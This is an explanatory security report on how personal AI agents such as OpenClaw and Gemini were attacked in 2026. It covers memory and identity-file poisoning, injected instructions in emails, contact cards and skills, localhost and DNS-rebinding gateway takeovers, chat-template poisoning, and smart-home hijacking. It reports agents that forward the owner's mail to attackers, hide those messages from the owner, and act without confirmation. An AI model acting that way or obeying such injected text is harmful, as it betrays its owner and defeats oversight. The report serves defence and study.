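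MITRE added the HiddenLayer case to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, under the title "Command & Control via Prompt Injection". It was one of four OpenClaw cases MITRE examined that month. The others involved control panels exposed to the internet, a malicious skill, and a web page that reached the agent's local control port. MITRE calls the hijacked model a "command & control implant". This stretches the usual meaning of "implant", because the part of HiddenLayer's attack that persisted was text in a file.

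MITRE's list of techniques accompanying the cases puts poisoned memory and context under persistence. It puts changes to the agent's configuration under defence evasion, because an attacker can use them to switch off protections. Zenity's Telegram channel shows that a configuration change can also provide persistence. MITRE rated both techniques "demonstrated", a step below "realized", its term for techniques that attackers have used in practice. The list has no entry for lateral movement.

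### Settings the agent can change

Both attacks worked because OpenClaw could edit the files and settings that controlled it. McCauley and colleagues compare this with the computer security rule "write xor execute", which lets a program write to an area of memory or run code from it, but not both. An attacker who slips data into memory then can't simply run it. OpenClaw's text files break the equivalent rule for language models. The agent writes to them in one session and takes instructions from them in the next, so a hidden order that works once can become permanent.

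This makes OpenClaw a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Its permission to update its notes is useful, but an attacker can exploit that permission to change the file that describes whom the agent should serve.

The agent also has no good way to detect the change. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) notes that OpenClaw stores its memory and configuration as plain files with no integrity check, so when the agent reloads its memory, it treats an added passage as something it wrote itself. Adding a warning to SOUL.md helps only partly, because the model still has to interpret and obey it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* recommends putting checks in the code that carries out tool requests, where enforcement does not depend on the model resisting injected text.

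Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how much altered files change an agent's behaviour. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe (in test mode), using accounts they controlled. They devised 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing a passport scan to an outsider or refunding every recent customer. In most tests, they altered the agent's stored files in one session and made a request that could trigger the harm in another. They counted an attack as successful if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

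| Model | No tampering | False facts in memory or conversation | Altered identity files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% |

In one case, the agent initially treated a batch of refunds as a serious financial step and asked before issuing them. The researchers then got it to record that regular batches of refunds were normal practice. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", it issued the refunds without checking. The model could still recognise a risky action, but the false note made this one look routine.

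These percentages don't estimate how often a poisoned document would succeed. Wang and colleagues sent their requests through Telegram, as an owner would, so the agent had more reason to obey them than text hidden in a file. They also supplied the later request that triggered the harm. An outside attacker would have to wait for the owner to make such a request, or get their own channel to the agent, as Zenity did.

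In February, the security company Lakera demonstrated something closer to that situation. Someone without administrator rights sent messages in a Discord channel that gradually changed the agent's memory, until the agent opened remote access to the computer. The computer was a laboratory machine, and the agent ran on it with administrator rights.

Wang and colleagues then tried to protect the files by telling the agent to handle them carefully and wait for the owner's approval before editing. The success rate of malicious edits fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the success rate of legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. They conclude that an agent that learns by editing its own files has to trade learning against safety.

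Those figures may overstate the trade-off. The test checked whether a file had changed, so it would have counted a legitimate update awaiting the owner's approval as blocked. With a working approval screen, the owner could have let it through. The owner would instead face more interruptions, and might start approving edits without reading them.

A checklist that the agent had to work through before each action worked better than safety advice added to its files. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the checklist reduced the attack success rate to 17.5% for attacks that used false facts and 9.2% for those that altered identity files. It helped much less against malicious skills, whose scripts run without the model examining them.

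### Attacks on versions with more defences

OpenClaw already labelled some outside content as untrusted when HiddenLayer tested it, but McCauley and colleagues got past the labels with markers that resembled the real ones. By spring the project had strengthened the labelling and begun scanning skills in its marketplace. Two security companies then looked for text that reached the model without a label.

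Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* (about March 2026) demonstrates an attack using a skill that was harmless when the user installed it from GitHub. Setup involved adding one line to HEARTBEAT.md so that the agent would run the skill's maintenance routine, which included applying updates from the skill's author. The author later published an update containing an order to send OpenClaw's configuration file to an outside address. Because the order was now in a local file, OpenClaw did not label it as outside content, and the agent followed it at the next heartbeat.

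OpenClaw did not accept this as a vulnerability, arguing that a user who points the heartbeat at someone else's routine has chosen to trust that person. The argument has some merit, because the attack needs more help from the victim than Zenity's or HiddenLayer's did. Terra replied that the user approved the instructions as they were at installation, but the attacker could change them at any time afterwards. Conventional software updates carry the same risk, but a scanner built to detect malicious code is more likely to miss a plain-English instruction.

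Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* tested OpenClaw with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An instruction hidden in an image failed, but the agent downloaded and ran a test script when similar instructions were hidden in the name on a shared contact card or the label on a shared map location. OpenClaw inserted those fields directly into the user's message, where the model couldn't tell them from the user's own words. The chat application showed only the start of a long contact name, so the victim would not have seen the instruction. Version 2026.4.23 of OpenClaw, released in April, moved these fields into a separate block of untrusted data.

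Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs tried to reproduce the early attacks that month and mostly couldn't. In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, he describes sending a long series of malicious emails to an account that OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.4, summarised every hour. The agent identified many as injection attempts and left the user to judge the doubtful ones. Walsh credits both the newer model and OpenClaw's labelling.

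The agent copied claims from Walsh's emails into its daily notes but left out the warnings it had attached when it first read the emails. If Walsh repeated a claim over several days, it could move from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw loads for every task. Walsh rarely needed more than four emails to establish a false claim as fact. After three emails on one theme, the agent recorded the attacker's address as another of the owner's accounts.

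Walsh could then email the agent orders from that address. The agent changed its email script to forward all new mail to the attacker, and edited its instructions to leave the attacker's messages out of the owner's summaries. As in Zenity's demonstration, fixing one file would not have been enough, because the altered script would have kept forwarding mail after someone cleaned the memory.

An outside attacker would find this harder than Walsh did, because Walsh worked out why the first forwarding attempts had failed by reading the agent's logs, which an outsider couldn't have seen. The owner also received summaries that mentioned the suspicious emails. An assistant that reads mail without reporting on each message would give less warning.

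Strong models seem to resist single emails well. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to extract a secret file from an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. More than 6,000 emails arrived and none succeeded. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply to emails, and never to reveal the file or edit its own files because of one. The contest measured whether the secret leaked, so it provides little evidence about whether the assistant would resist a slow attempt to change what it believes about its owner.

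### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for changing the gateway's configuration but blocks it from changing certain settings. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) records that the list of blocked settings was incomplete, so a hijacked model could use the tool to save changes to the sandbox rules, the login settings and the list of enabled plugins, among other things. The most direct response to the self-editing problem came in April 2026, when version 2026.4.20 extended the list of blocked settings.

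OpenClaw abandoned that approach in version 2026.4.23, three releases later by version number. According to *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a May entry in the same database, the number of settings had grown faster than the hand-maintained list of forbidden ones. The agent can now change only a few low-risk settings, such as some model options and whether it answers in a group chat without being mentioned. The tool rejects all other changes, including changes to any new setting that nobody has considered yet. An attempt to add an attacker's Telegram account through this tool should now fail.

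However, the restriction applies to only one tool. The configuration is a file in the owner's home folder, and the agent can normally run commands with its owner's rights, so a hijacked agent could in principle edit the file from the command line. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* raises the same possibility, as a theoretical concern, for the agent's own program code. The restriction also leaves SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and HEARTBEAT.md editable.

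The effect of the April change therefore depends on what the agent may run. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed unrestricted commands with no approval prompt as the default on the owner's computer. Owners can choose stricter modes that block all commands, allow only those on a list, or ask before running any that are not on it. In another mode, a second model reviews commands that are not on the list and refers doubtful ones to a person. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* presented this review mode as a possible future default, but added, "We are not changing the default today."

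OpenClaw's *Security*, in a copy from July, warns that safety rules in the model's standing instructions do not solve prompt injection on their own, and advises owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. For firm enforcement, it points to limits on tools, command approvals, sandboxing and lists of approved senders. It recommends turning off the configuration and scheduling tools for any agent that handles untrusted content, which would include almost any assistant that reads its owner's email. The page also describes an optional sandbox in which the agent can read but not edit its workspace files. This comes close to the separation that McCauley and colleagues wanted, but the assistant can no longer update its own notes.

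OpenClaw does not treat a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also bypasses an access rule, a login check or a sandbox. Zenity's attack would not have counted, because it used permissions the owner had already granted. The policy fits a product for one trusted user, but it leaves the most important protections to people who may never open the security settings.

In October, *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposed dividing the agent's memory into separate zones. In its tests, poisoned files were transferred from one OpenClaw installation to a fresh one with no record of the earlier conversation, which separated the files' effect from that of the original injection. In late November, the official SOUL.md template still contained text inviting the agent to rewrite the file.

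## Web pages and outsiders that reach an agent's local control port

Zenity and HiddenLayer took over OpenClaw by getting its model to follow hidden text. An attacker who can connect directly to OpenClaw's gateway may not need to influence the model, because the gateway accepts orders to change settings and run commands. In 2026, researchers found several ways to connect directly to OpenClaw and other agent software from an ordinary web page.

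### Why agents listen on a local port

A port is a numbered entry point where a program waits for other programs to connect. An assistant that runs all day needs one because its parts are separate programs. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's command-line tool, web dashboard and Mac companion app all connect to its gateway through a port. Phones and other computers can also register as "nodes" with the gateway, which can then send them commands. Someone who controls the port may therefore be able to reach devices beyond the computer that runs the agent.

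By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only through localhost, the computer's internal address. Other machines can't connect to that address, so developers often assume that any localhost connection comes from the computer's owner and skip security checks they would apply to outside connections.

A web browser breaks this assumption because it runs on the owner's computer but also runs JavaScript, the code that websites include in their pages. If that code opens a connection to localhost, the connection stays inside the machine and never passes through the home router or company firewall.

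Browsers' same-origin policy stops a page from one site from freely exchanging data with another site or with a local program. It doesn't cover WebSockets, the long-lived two-way connections that many dashboards use. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser sends the address of the site the page came from (its "origin"), and the receiving program has to refuse unfamiliar origins. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, calls the resulting weakness the "localhost gap".

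An agent that browses the web can open the same route even if its owner doesn't visit any pages. If the agent loads pages in a browser on the owner's computer, the code in those pages runs on the same machine as any programs listening on local ports.

### DNS rebinding

Some local programs use ordinary web requests, to which the same-origin policy does apply, but DNS rebinding can get around it. DNS translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. A browser decides whether two requests belong to the same site by comparing the names, without checking the addresses behind them.

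The attacker registers a domain name and controls its DNS entry. When the victim opens the attacker's page, the entry points to the attacker's server, which supplies the page's code. The attacker then changes the entry to point to localhost, the victim's own computer. When the code requests more data from that name, the browser looks it up again and sends the request to a program on that computer. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the program as part of the attacker's site and passes its reply to the attacker's code, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's network.

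The request still contains the attacker's domain name, so a local program can stop this attack by rejecting requests that don't name "localhost". In April 2024, Doussot (2024) reported in *Technical Advisory*, written for the security company NCC Group, that attackers could use DNS rebinding to reach Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, and steal files through it. Ollama fixed the flaw, and its current defences include the name check. Two years later, the makers of another product accidentally turned that check off.

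### Four flaws from 2026

All four cases below are demonstrations by researchers, none of whom reported an attack on a real user. The CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Flaw | What the software trusted | What the attacker gained | How the developers fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw (published 1 February) | A gateway address in a link, and connections from any website | The owner's access token, then commands on the computer | OpenClaw asks before it connects to a new gateway |
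| ClawJacked in OpenClaw (26 February) | Any connection through localhost | Full control of the gateway, after guessing its password | An update within 24 hours, version 2026.2.25 |
| AutoJack in AutoGen Studio (18 June) | Pages opened by a local agent, and a command contained in the request | Any program, run under the developer's account | The port requires a login where one is set up, and ignores commands in the connection request |
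| CVE-2026-65105 in NemoClaw (25 August) | Anything that could reach the model server | Control of the model server and lasting hidden instructions | The model server listens only on localhost, behind a program that checks a token |

#### A link that gave away the token

OpenClaw's web dashboard accepted a gateway address from a link, saved it and immediately connected to it, sending the owner's access token. As depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes, an attacker could therefore steal the token with a link that gave their own server as the gateway.

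In most installations the gateway listened only on localhost, so an attacker elsewhere could have done little with the token alone. The depthfirst researcher got around this by going through the victim's browser. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check the origin of WebSocket connections, so code on the malicious page could connect to it from the victim's own computer and present the stolen token. An entry in GitLab's advisory database confirms that an installation limited to localhost was still vulnerable.

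The token also allowed changes to OpenClaw's safety settings. The researcher used it to turn off the approval prompt for dangerous commands and to make commands run directly on the computer instead of in a sealed container. A command from the web page then ran without the owner's approval. A container should still protect the computer when another defense fails. This one had no flaw, but anyone with the owner's token could turn it off.

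OpenClaw quickly added a confirmation step before the dashboard connects to a new gateway. Versions up to 2026.1.24-1 are vulnerable. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation only as a proof of concept.

#### Guessing the password from a web page

The new confirmation step stopped the token from leaking, but websites could still connect to the gateway. Less than four weeks later, Oasis Security published an attack, known as ClawJacked, that needed no stolen token. Code on a web page connected to the gateway and guessed the owner's password.

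OpenClaw limited password guesses, except over localhost connections, where it also didn't log failed attempts. The researchers made hundreds of guesses per second from a browser. They estimate that trying a list of common passwords would take less than a second, and a large dictionary a few minutes. Once it had guessed the password, the page's code registered itself as a trusted device. OpenClaw normally asked the owner to confirm new devices, but it automatically approved those on localhost.

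Oasis Security goes too far in concluding that a password chosen by a human "doesn't stand a chance", since a long and unusual passphrase would not be in any dictionary. Instead of a password, owners could protect the gateway with a long random token, which nobody could guess at hundreds of attempts per second.

Once connected, the attacker could read the gateway's settings and logs, give the agent orders and list every paired device with its network address. Oasis Security says the attacker could also run commands on any of those devices. In the demonstration, the researchers guessed the password and talked to the agent, but they don't report running anything on a second device. If this works as described, an attacker could get from a web page to another machine in unusually few steps, because the owner has already given the gateway permission to control that machine.

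#### An agent that opens the page itself

AutoGen Studio, made by Microsoft's research arm, is a prototyping tool for developers to build and test groups of agents. Microsoft (2026) found that the development version had a port for starting tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A request to this port could name any program, and AutoGen Studio would start it.

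Turning on a login in AutoGen Studio's settings protected other parts of the program but left this port open. The general login code skipped MCP connections because its developers expected the MCP code to do its own check, but nobody had written that check.

Microsoft named the attack AutoJack and demonstrated it with an agent that summarises web pages. The researchers gave the agent the address of a malicious page, which it opened in its own browser. The page's code then connected to AutoGen Studio on the same computer and launched the Windows calculator. An attacker could have launched malware instead. The agent was a confused deputy because it supplied access to localhost that the attacker lacked.

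Microsoft's explanation does not make clear why the port accepted the malicious page. The port accepted only connections whose origin was localhost, which would have blocked such a page in the developer's own browser. Microsoft argues that a page in the agent's browser passes because the agent is local, but it also says that the origin of a page's code is whatever site the agent visited, so the port should have refused the page. The page may have passed because Microsoft ran the test on a single workstation. The argument does hold for agents that can run code, because a program outside a browser can report any origin.

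Few people were at risk. The Hacker News (2026) found the vulnerable code in two pre-release builds on PyPI, the site from which developers usually install Python software, although Microsoft says the code never reached PyPI. A normal installation ignores pre-releases, so only developers who had asked for one of those builds, or who had built AutoGen Studio from its current source code, had the flaw. In June neither build had been withdrawn, and developers had to get the fix from GitHub.

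The fixed AutoGen Studio stores the command on the server in advance and accepts only a session number from the connection. MCP connections also go through the normal login. Microsoft advises developers to restrict which programs an MCP request can start, although its description of the fix includes no such restriction. It also recommends running a browsing agent under a different user account, or in a container or virtual machine, to keep its identity separate from the developer's. The Hacker News suggests running the agent and AutoGen Studio in separate containers or virtual machines, because the attack works only when they share a localhost.

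#### Instructions planted underneath the agent

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and can use Ollama to run the model on the owner's computer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March as a safer way to run agents like OpenClaw. The flaw came from connecting the sandbox to the model.

A program inside the sandbox can't reach the computer's localhost, where Ollama normally listens, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on all the computer's network connections. Itach and Luz (2026) found in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that this made DNS rebinding possible again, because Ollama skips its name check whenever it listens on anything besides localhost. It presumably does so because other machines then have legitimate reasons to use other names. Ollama has no password, so a web page could use all its functions.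 Any device on the same local network could also connect, without DNS rebinding, although the installer displayed a message to the owner saying that Ollama was on localhost.

Itach and Luz used this access to change what the model would read. They first considered adding a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, but OpenClaw sends its own, so Ollama would have ignored theirs. Instead, they changed the model's chat template, which assembles the messages and their source markers into the text that the model reads. The altered template added the attackers' sentence to every system prompt that OpenClaw sent.

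In the demonstration, the agent first answered a question normally, but after a browser on the same computer opened the malicious page, it answered the same question with a marker the researchers had planted. The change affected every program that used the model and lasted across conversations. An owner who inspected SOUL.md or OpenClaw's memory would have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest an attacker could use the method to weaken code or leak files, but they showed only the marker, and a model might resist a more harmful instruction.

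NVIDIA's own assessment is narrower. It rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and listed the likely results as information disclosure and denial of service, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The catalogue entry reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) gives the effect on integrity as "none", which would mean an attacker can't alter anything, and this is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which researchers altered the model. The rating is also for an attacker on a neighbouring network who needs no action by the user, so NVIDIA may mainly have had in mind other devices on the local network.

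The repaired design keeps Ollama on localhost and puts a proxy, a program that relays requests, in front of it. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* says the proxy requires a random token before forwarding almost any request. The software around the sandbox adds the token, so the agent never sees it and can't be tricked into revealing it. The proxy does not cover installations that use WSL, the Windows feature for running Linux programs. When NemoClaw installs or restarts Ollama on the Windows side, it still makes Ollama listen on all connections. The published flaw concerns NemoClaw for Linux, but if Ollama behaves the same way on Windows, the weakness Itach and Luz described may remain there.

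Updating may also leave an altered model in place, because the template is stored with the model and the fix changes who can reach Ollama. An owner who suspects tampering would need to compare the template with a clean copy or download the model again. eSecurity Planet adds that NVIDIA lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so that version number alone doesn't show whether an installation is safe.

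### Where prompt injection comes in

Developers can fully repair faults like these, which may not be possible for prompt injection, but a fully updated gateway does not stop the agent from obeying a poisoned document. A model that recognised every malicious instruction would still not have prevented CVE-2026-25253 or the password guessing in ClawJacked, because neither attack involved the model.

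An attacker can also use prompt injection to set up one of these attacks. With AutoJack, hidden text in a comment on a news site could send the agent to the malicious page, where the page's code would carry out the rest of the attack. The model would only have to follow an instruction to open a link, which agents do readily, as Rehberger found with Devin. It would never receive an instruction to download or run anything. Microsoft notes that its injection filter might catch the text that steers the agent but doesn't inspect the code that runs in the browser.

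In the NemoClaw attack, the attacker first exploits a software flaw to put instructions in the system prompt. Models generally give more weight to the system prompt than to a web page. ClawJacked gives the attacker a similar advantage, because orders sent through the gateway seem to come from the owner rather than from an outside document that the agent might distrust.

### Control panels open to the internet

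An attacker can connect to the gateway directly, without going through a browser, if the owner has made it reachable from the internet. Owners may do this deliberately, to use the assistant while away from home, or by mistake when they set it up on a rented server.

In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw servers in a cursory search, according to Krebs on Security (2026). O'Reilly warned that an outsider who gets into one can read its configuration file, including every key and token the agent uses, read months of private messages from all the connected services, and send messages as the owner. Because the owner sees those services through the agent, the outsider could also hide or rewrite messages before the owner reads them.

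The security company SecurityScorecard soon published much larger numbers after scanning the whole internet for addresses that hosted an OpenClaw control panel. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 such addresses in 76 countries, with 12,812 installations flagged as vulnerable to remote code execution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gave a higher total from the same research, and the news report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gave an even higher one.

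The totals probably differ because SecurityScorecard kept counting. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) describes a live dashboard that the company updated every 15 minutes. The percentages are harder to interpret. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% of installations were vulnerable to remote code execution. But the 12,812 flagged installations are about 45% of 28,663, and would be 35.4% only if the total were around 36,000. News reports also say that 63% of installations had at least one vulnerability of any kind. The percentages seem to come from different moments or use different definitions, so applying one of them to the total of 135,000 would be a mistake.

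"Exposed" means that something at a public address answered like an OpenClaw control panel. The label doesn't show whether the panel had a password or whether anyone had logged in. Some of the panels may have belonged to test servers with nothing valuable, and one owner's installation could appear at several addresses over time. Attackers also couldn't necessarily get into an installation immediately just because it was flagged for remote code execution. To exploit CVE-2026-25253, for example, they needed the owner to open a malicious link or page.

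Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed installations to earlier breach activity. This doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw. The activity may have involved another program or, on a rented server, a previous customer who had the same address.

SecurityScorecard's scans missed every installation that listened only on localhost, which depthfirst says is how most people ran OpenClaw. Those installations were still vulnerable to the browser attacks until their owners updated them. The number of exposed panels is therefore a poor estimate of how many installations an attacker could have reached.

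### A stolen gateway token

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, reported a real infection in which an infostealer copied a victim's OpenClaw files. An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for saved passwords and other valuable data and sends them to a criminal. This one reached the computer by some conventional route and wasn't targeting OpenClaw. Hudson Rock thinks it picked up the OpenClaw files while searching for ordinary secrets.

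Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* describes an infostealer that took the main configuration file, which contained the victim's email address and gateway token. It also took a file holding the private key that identified the victim's device to OpenClaw. An attacker might use that key to pass as a trusted device. The infostealer also took SOUL.md and memory files, which can reveal much about the owner's life and work.

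If the assistant's port was reachable from elsewhere, as on an exposed server, the attacker could have used the token to log in as the owner. Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone tried. If the gateway listened only on localhost, the attacker would have faced the same obstacle as the depthfirst researcher and needed another way in, such as the victim's browser or the malware already on the computer.

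The owner would have to remove the infostealer and replace the token and any other keys in the stolen files. Hudson Rock expects infostealer developers to add dedicated modules for agents' files, as they already have for Chrome and Telegram.

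## Home devices: what a hijacked assistant can operate and what it can break into

The attacks described so far mostly ended on the computer that ran the agent. A home usually has other devices that might interest an attacker, such as a network drive with family files, a camera, or heating controlled from a phone. An attacker who hijacks an assistant can reach them in two ways. The attacker can have the assistant operate devices the owner has connected it to, such as the heating. If the assistant runs on a computer in the house, the attacker can also use that computer to connect to other devices on the home network and try to break into them.

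Whether a hijacked assistant operates a home device or breaks into it, a stranger gains control of it, but the defences differ. An assistant with access to the heating can control it from wherever the assistant's software runs, so rearranging the home network doesn't help. A printer on the same network as a compromised laptop is exposed even if it was never connected to the assistant.

### The calendar invitation

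Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) gave the best-known demonstration of an attacker operating devices through an assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, they used a Google Calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on the lights in an apartment. Another invitation made it start a Zoom call that streamed video from the user's phone. They used only their own accounts and surroundings. Engadget covered the work in *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* when the researchers presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

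Gemini divides its work among several agents. One reads the calendar, another controls household devices through Google Home, and a third opens applications on the phone. A central model, the orchestrator, decides which to call. Google had tried to contain a hijacked agent by letting only the orchestrator start other agents, and by keeping each agent's working text private. But the orchestrator still received each agent's answer. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent's answer included their titles, one of which contained the attacker's instructions.

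Google blocked injected text from immediately activating an unrelated agent, so an instruction to open the window at once would have failed. The researchers instead told Gemini to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and the user's next message then activated the home agent. The block presumably did not apply because Gemini was by then answering its user rather than reading a calendar. Rehberger had published this delayed trigger earlier, in an attack on Gemini's memory.

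The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. Google lets users limit invitations to known senders, but Nassi and colleagues expect that most have kept the default. They add that the restriction wouldn't stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, any of whom might have a motive.

Gemini passed the attacker's command to Google Home, as it would have passed on a request from the owner. The attacker never connected to the window or the home network. They could make the window do only what its normal controls allowed, and they couldn't have used this route to find the printer or copy files from a network drive.

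Nassi and colleagues use the term "on-device lateral movement" for an attack that moves from Gemini to other applications on the same phone, such as Zoom or the web browser. This worked only on Android. They contrast it with worms that spread from one person's assistant to another's. Their usage is broader than MITRE's definition, but the attacker did gain permissions. Although the calendar agent couldn't open a window or use the phone's camera, text that entered through it could make other software do both.

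### How serious the researchers thought it was

Nassi and colleagues rated the attacks with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. An attack's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker would need. A table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

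| Outcome | Impact | Risk without defences | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the window | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video through Zoom | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Turning the lights on or off | Moderate | High | Low |

The window received a critical rating for privacy because someone could photograph the occupant through it. The risk of a burglar climbing in was rated severe, one level lower. Many people would probably rank the burglary risk higher.

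Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed were high to critical, but their list has 10 such threats out of 14, or 71%. The 73% would fit if they counted the Zoom attack twice, since they ran it from both an invitation and an email.

The last column gives their judgement of the risk with five recommended defences in place, such as comparing what Gemini does with and without the outside text. They assumed that an attacker facing all five would need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. Under those assumptions the attack's six scores average 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point on any of the six would have moved the attack up a level and put the window back at high risk.

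Google received the report in February 2025 and introduced defences before the researchers published. Gemini began asking users to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices. Google also tightened its handling of links and improved the classifiers that look for injected instructions. It says it tested the defences by rerunning the researchers' attacks with many variations. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although Nassi and colleagues had filmed the attacks.

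### After the first fixes

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, then tested Gemini's voice assistant again. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks through phone notifications, which an attacker can trigger by sending a message in WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or almost any similar application. The old delayed trigger now failed every time. Yair got around the new check by making Gemini treat an ordinary spoken "yes" as approval for an action the user didn't know about. He could then operate windows, a boiler and lights again, and start a Zoom video stream.

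A confirmation step protects people only if they know what they are confirming. This is harder to ensure with a voice assistant, because someone who is driving or cooking hears the question without looking at the screen.

Yair also made Gemini save a false fact in its long-term memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. Both had failed in the calendar research. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so replacing the phone would not remove the false memory. For the same reason, SafeBreach warns that a message to someone's phone could affect what Gemini does on their tablet or smart speaker.

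Yair reported the attacks on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier stopped them. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no sign of anyone using them. Yair worked out how the check behaved by trial and error, without a processor cluster or inside information. The calendar paper's estimate therefore looks too optimistic for the defences Google had deployed by then, which were only some of the five.

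Google also limits which devices Gemini can control. According to Google's documentation, as quoted by Willison (2024) in November 2024, Gemini could run lights, heating, window coverings, vacuums and coffee makers but could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. For those actions, it gave the user a link to the Google Home app. This kind of limit is stronger than a confirmation, because an attacker can't persuade the model to use a control it doesn't have. But it is hard to decide by device type which controls to withhold, because a burglar can get in through an open ground-floor window as easily as through an unlocked door.

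More homes are likely to have such assistants soon. In 2026 Google offered other manufacturers ready-made designs for speakers and cameras that work with Gemini for Home, its household version of the assistant. Nobody appears to have published a comparable takeover of Gemini for Home speakers or of Alexa+, Amazon's equivalent, perhaps only because Gemini on phones has attracted more researchers. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* lists several older Alexa flaws, including one from 2020 that could have let attackers add or remove skills, but these were conventional software faults.

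An assistant with a microphone and camera could also pick up instructions from the room. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, acted out 17 short scenes, some with television speech or on-screen text that resembled a command, and asked AI models whether to act. The right answer was to do nothing in 14 of the scenes. A vision model wrongly acted in at most one of these without a transcript of the sound, but in four with one. Almost every set-up also ignored all three scenes that called for action, including a real fall. The sample is far too small to give reliable rates, and the models were modest in size. The results do show why a low injection rate can mislead, since a model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse most attacks.

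Devices that work through a company's servers also depend on that company's security. Fortune (2026) reported on Sammy Azdoufal, a robot vacuum owner who used a coding agent and ended up with access to about 7,000 vacuums through the manufacturer's servers. Nobody had hijacked an assistant, and the access did not come through the owners' home networks.

### What a computer on the home network can reach

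Gemini's main model runs in Google's data centres, but assistants such as OpenClaw often run on a computer in the house. When OpenClaw started deleting the email of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, according to Krebs on Security. An attacker who takes over such an assistant can act from a computer inside the home, and may keep control by altering the assistant's standing instructions.

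Most home routers put all devices, wired or Wi-Fi, on a single local network, which engineers call a flat network. Devices on it can usually send data straight to one another without passing through the router's firewall. Many devices also announce themselves on the network, which lets a phone find a printer without anyone typing an address, and a compromised laptop can receive the same announcements.

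After finding a device, the attacker still has to get into it, and what they gain varies widely by device. A printer may hold documents waiting to print, and sometimes a login for the folder where it saves scans. A network drive often holds the family's photographs, tax records and backups, which an attacker could copy or encrypt for ransom. A camera may show live video, although many models send their video to the manufacturer and make little available on the local network.

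The router is the most useful device for an attacker to control because all the household's internet traffic passes through it. An attacker who can change its settings could expose the home network to incoming connections or send people to the wrong servers. Encryption would still protect the contents of most web traffic, but the attacker would be well placed to try further attacks.

An attacker sometimes needs only to be on the same network as a device to break into it. Zero Day Initiative's *Amazon Smart Plug OTA Update Process Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone on the local network run their own code on the plug without logging in. Amazon has fixed the flaw. A smart plug stores little sensitive data, but it gives an attacker another device to work from, and few owners would think to check it.

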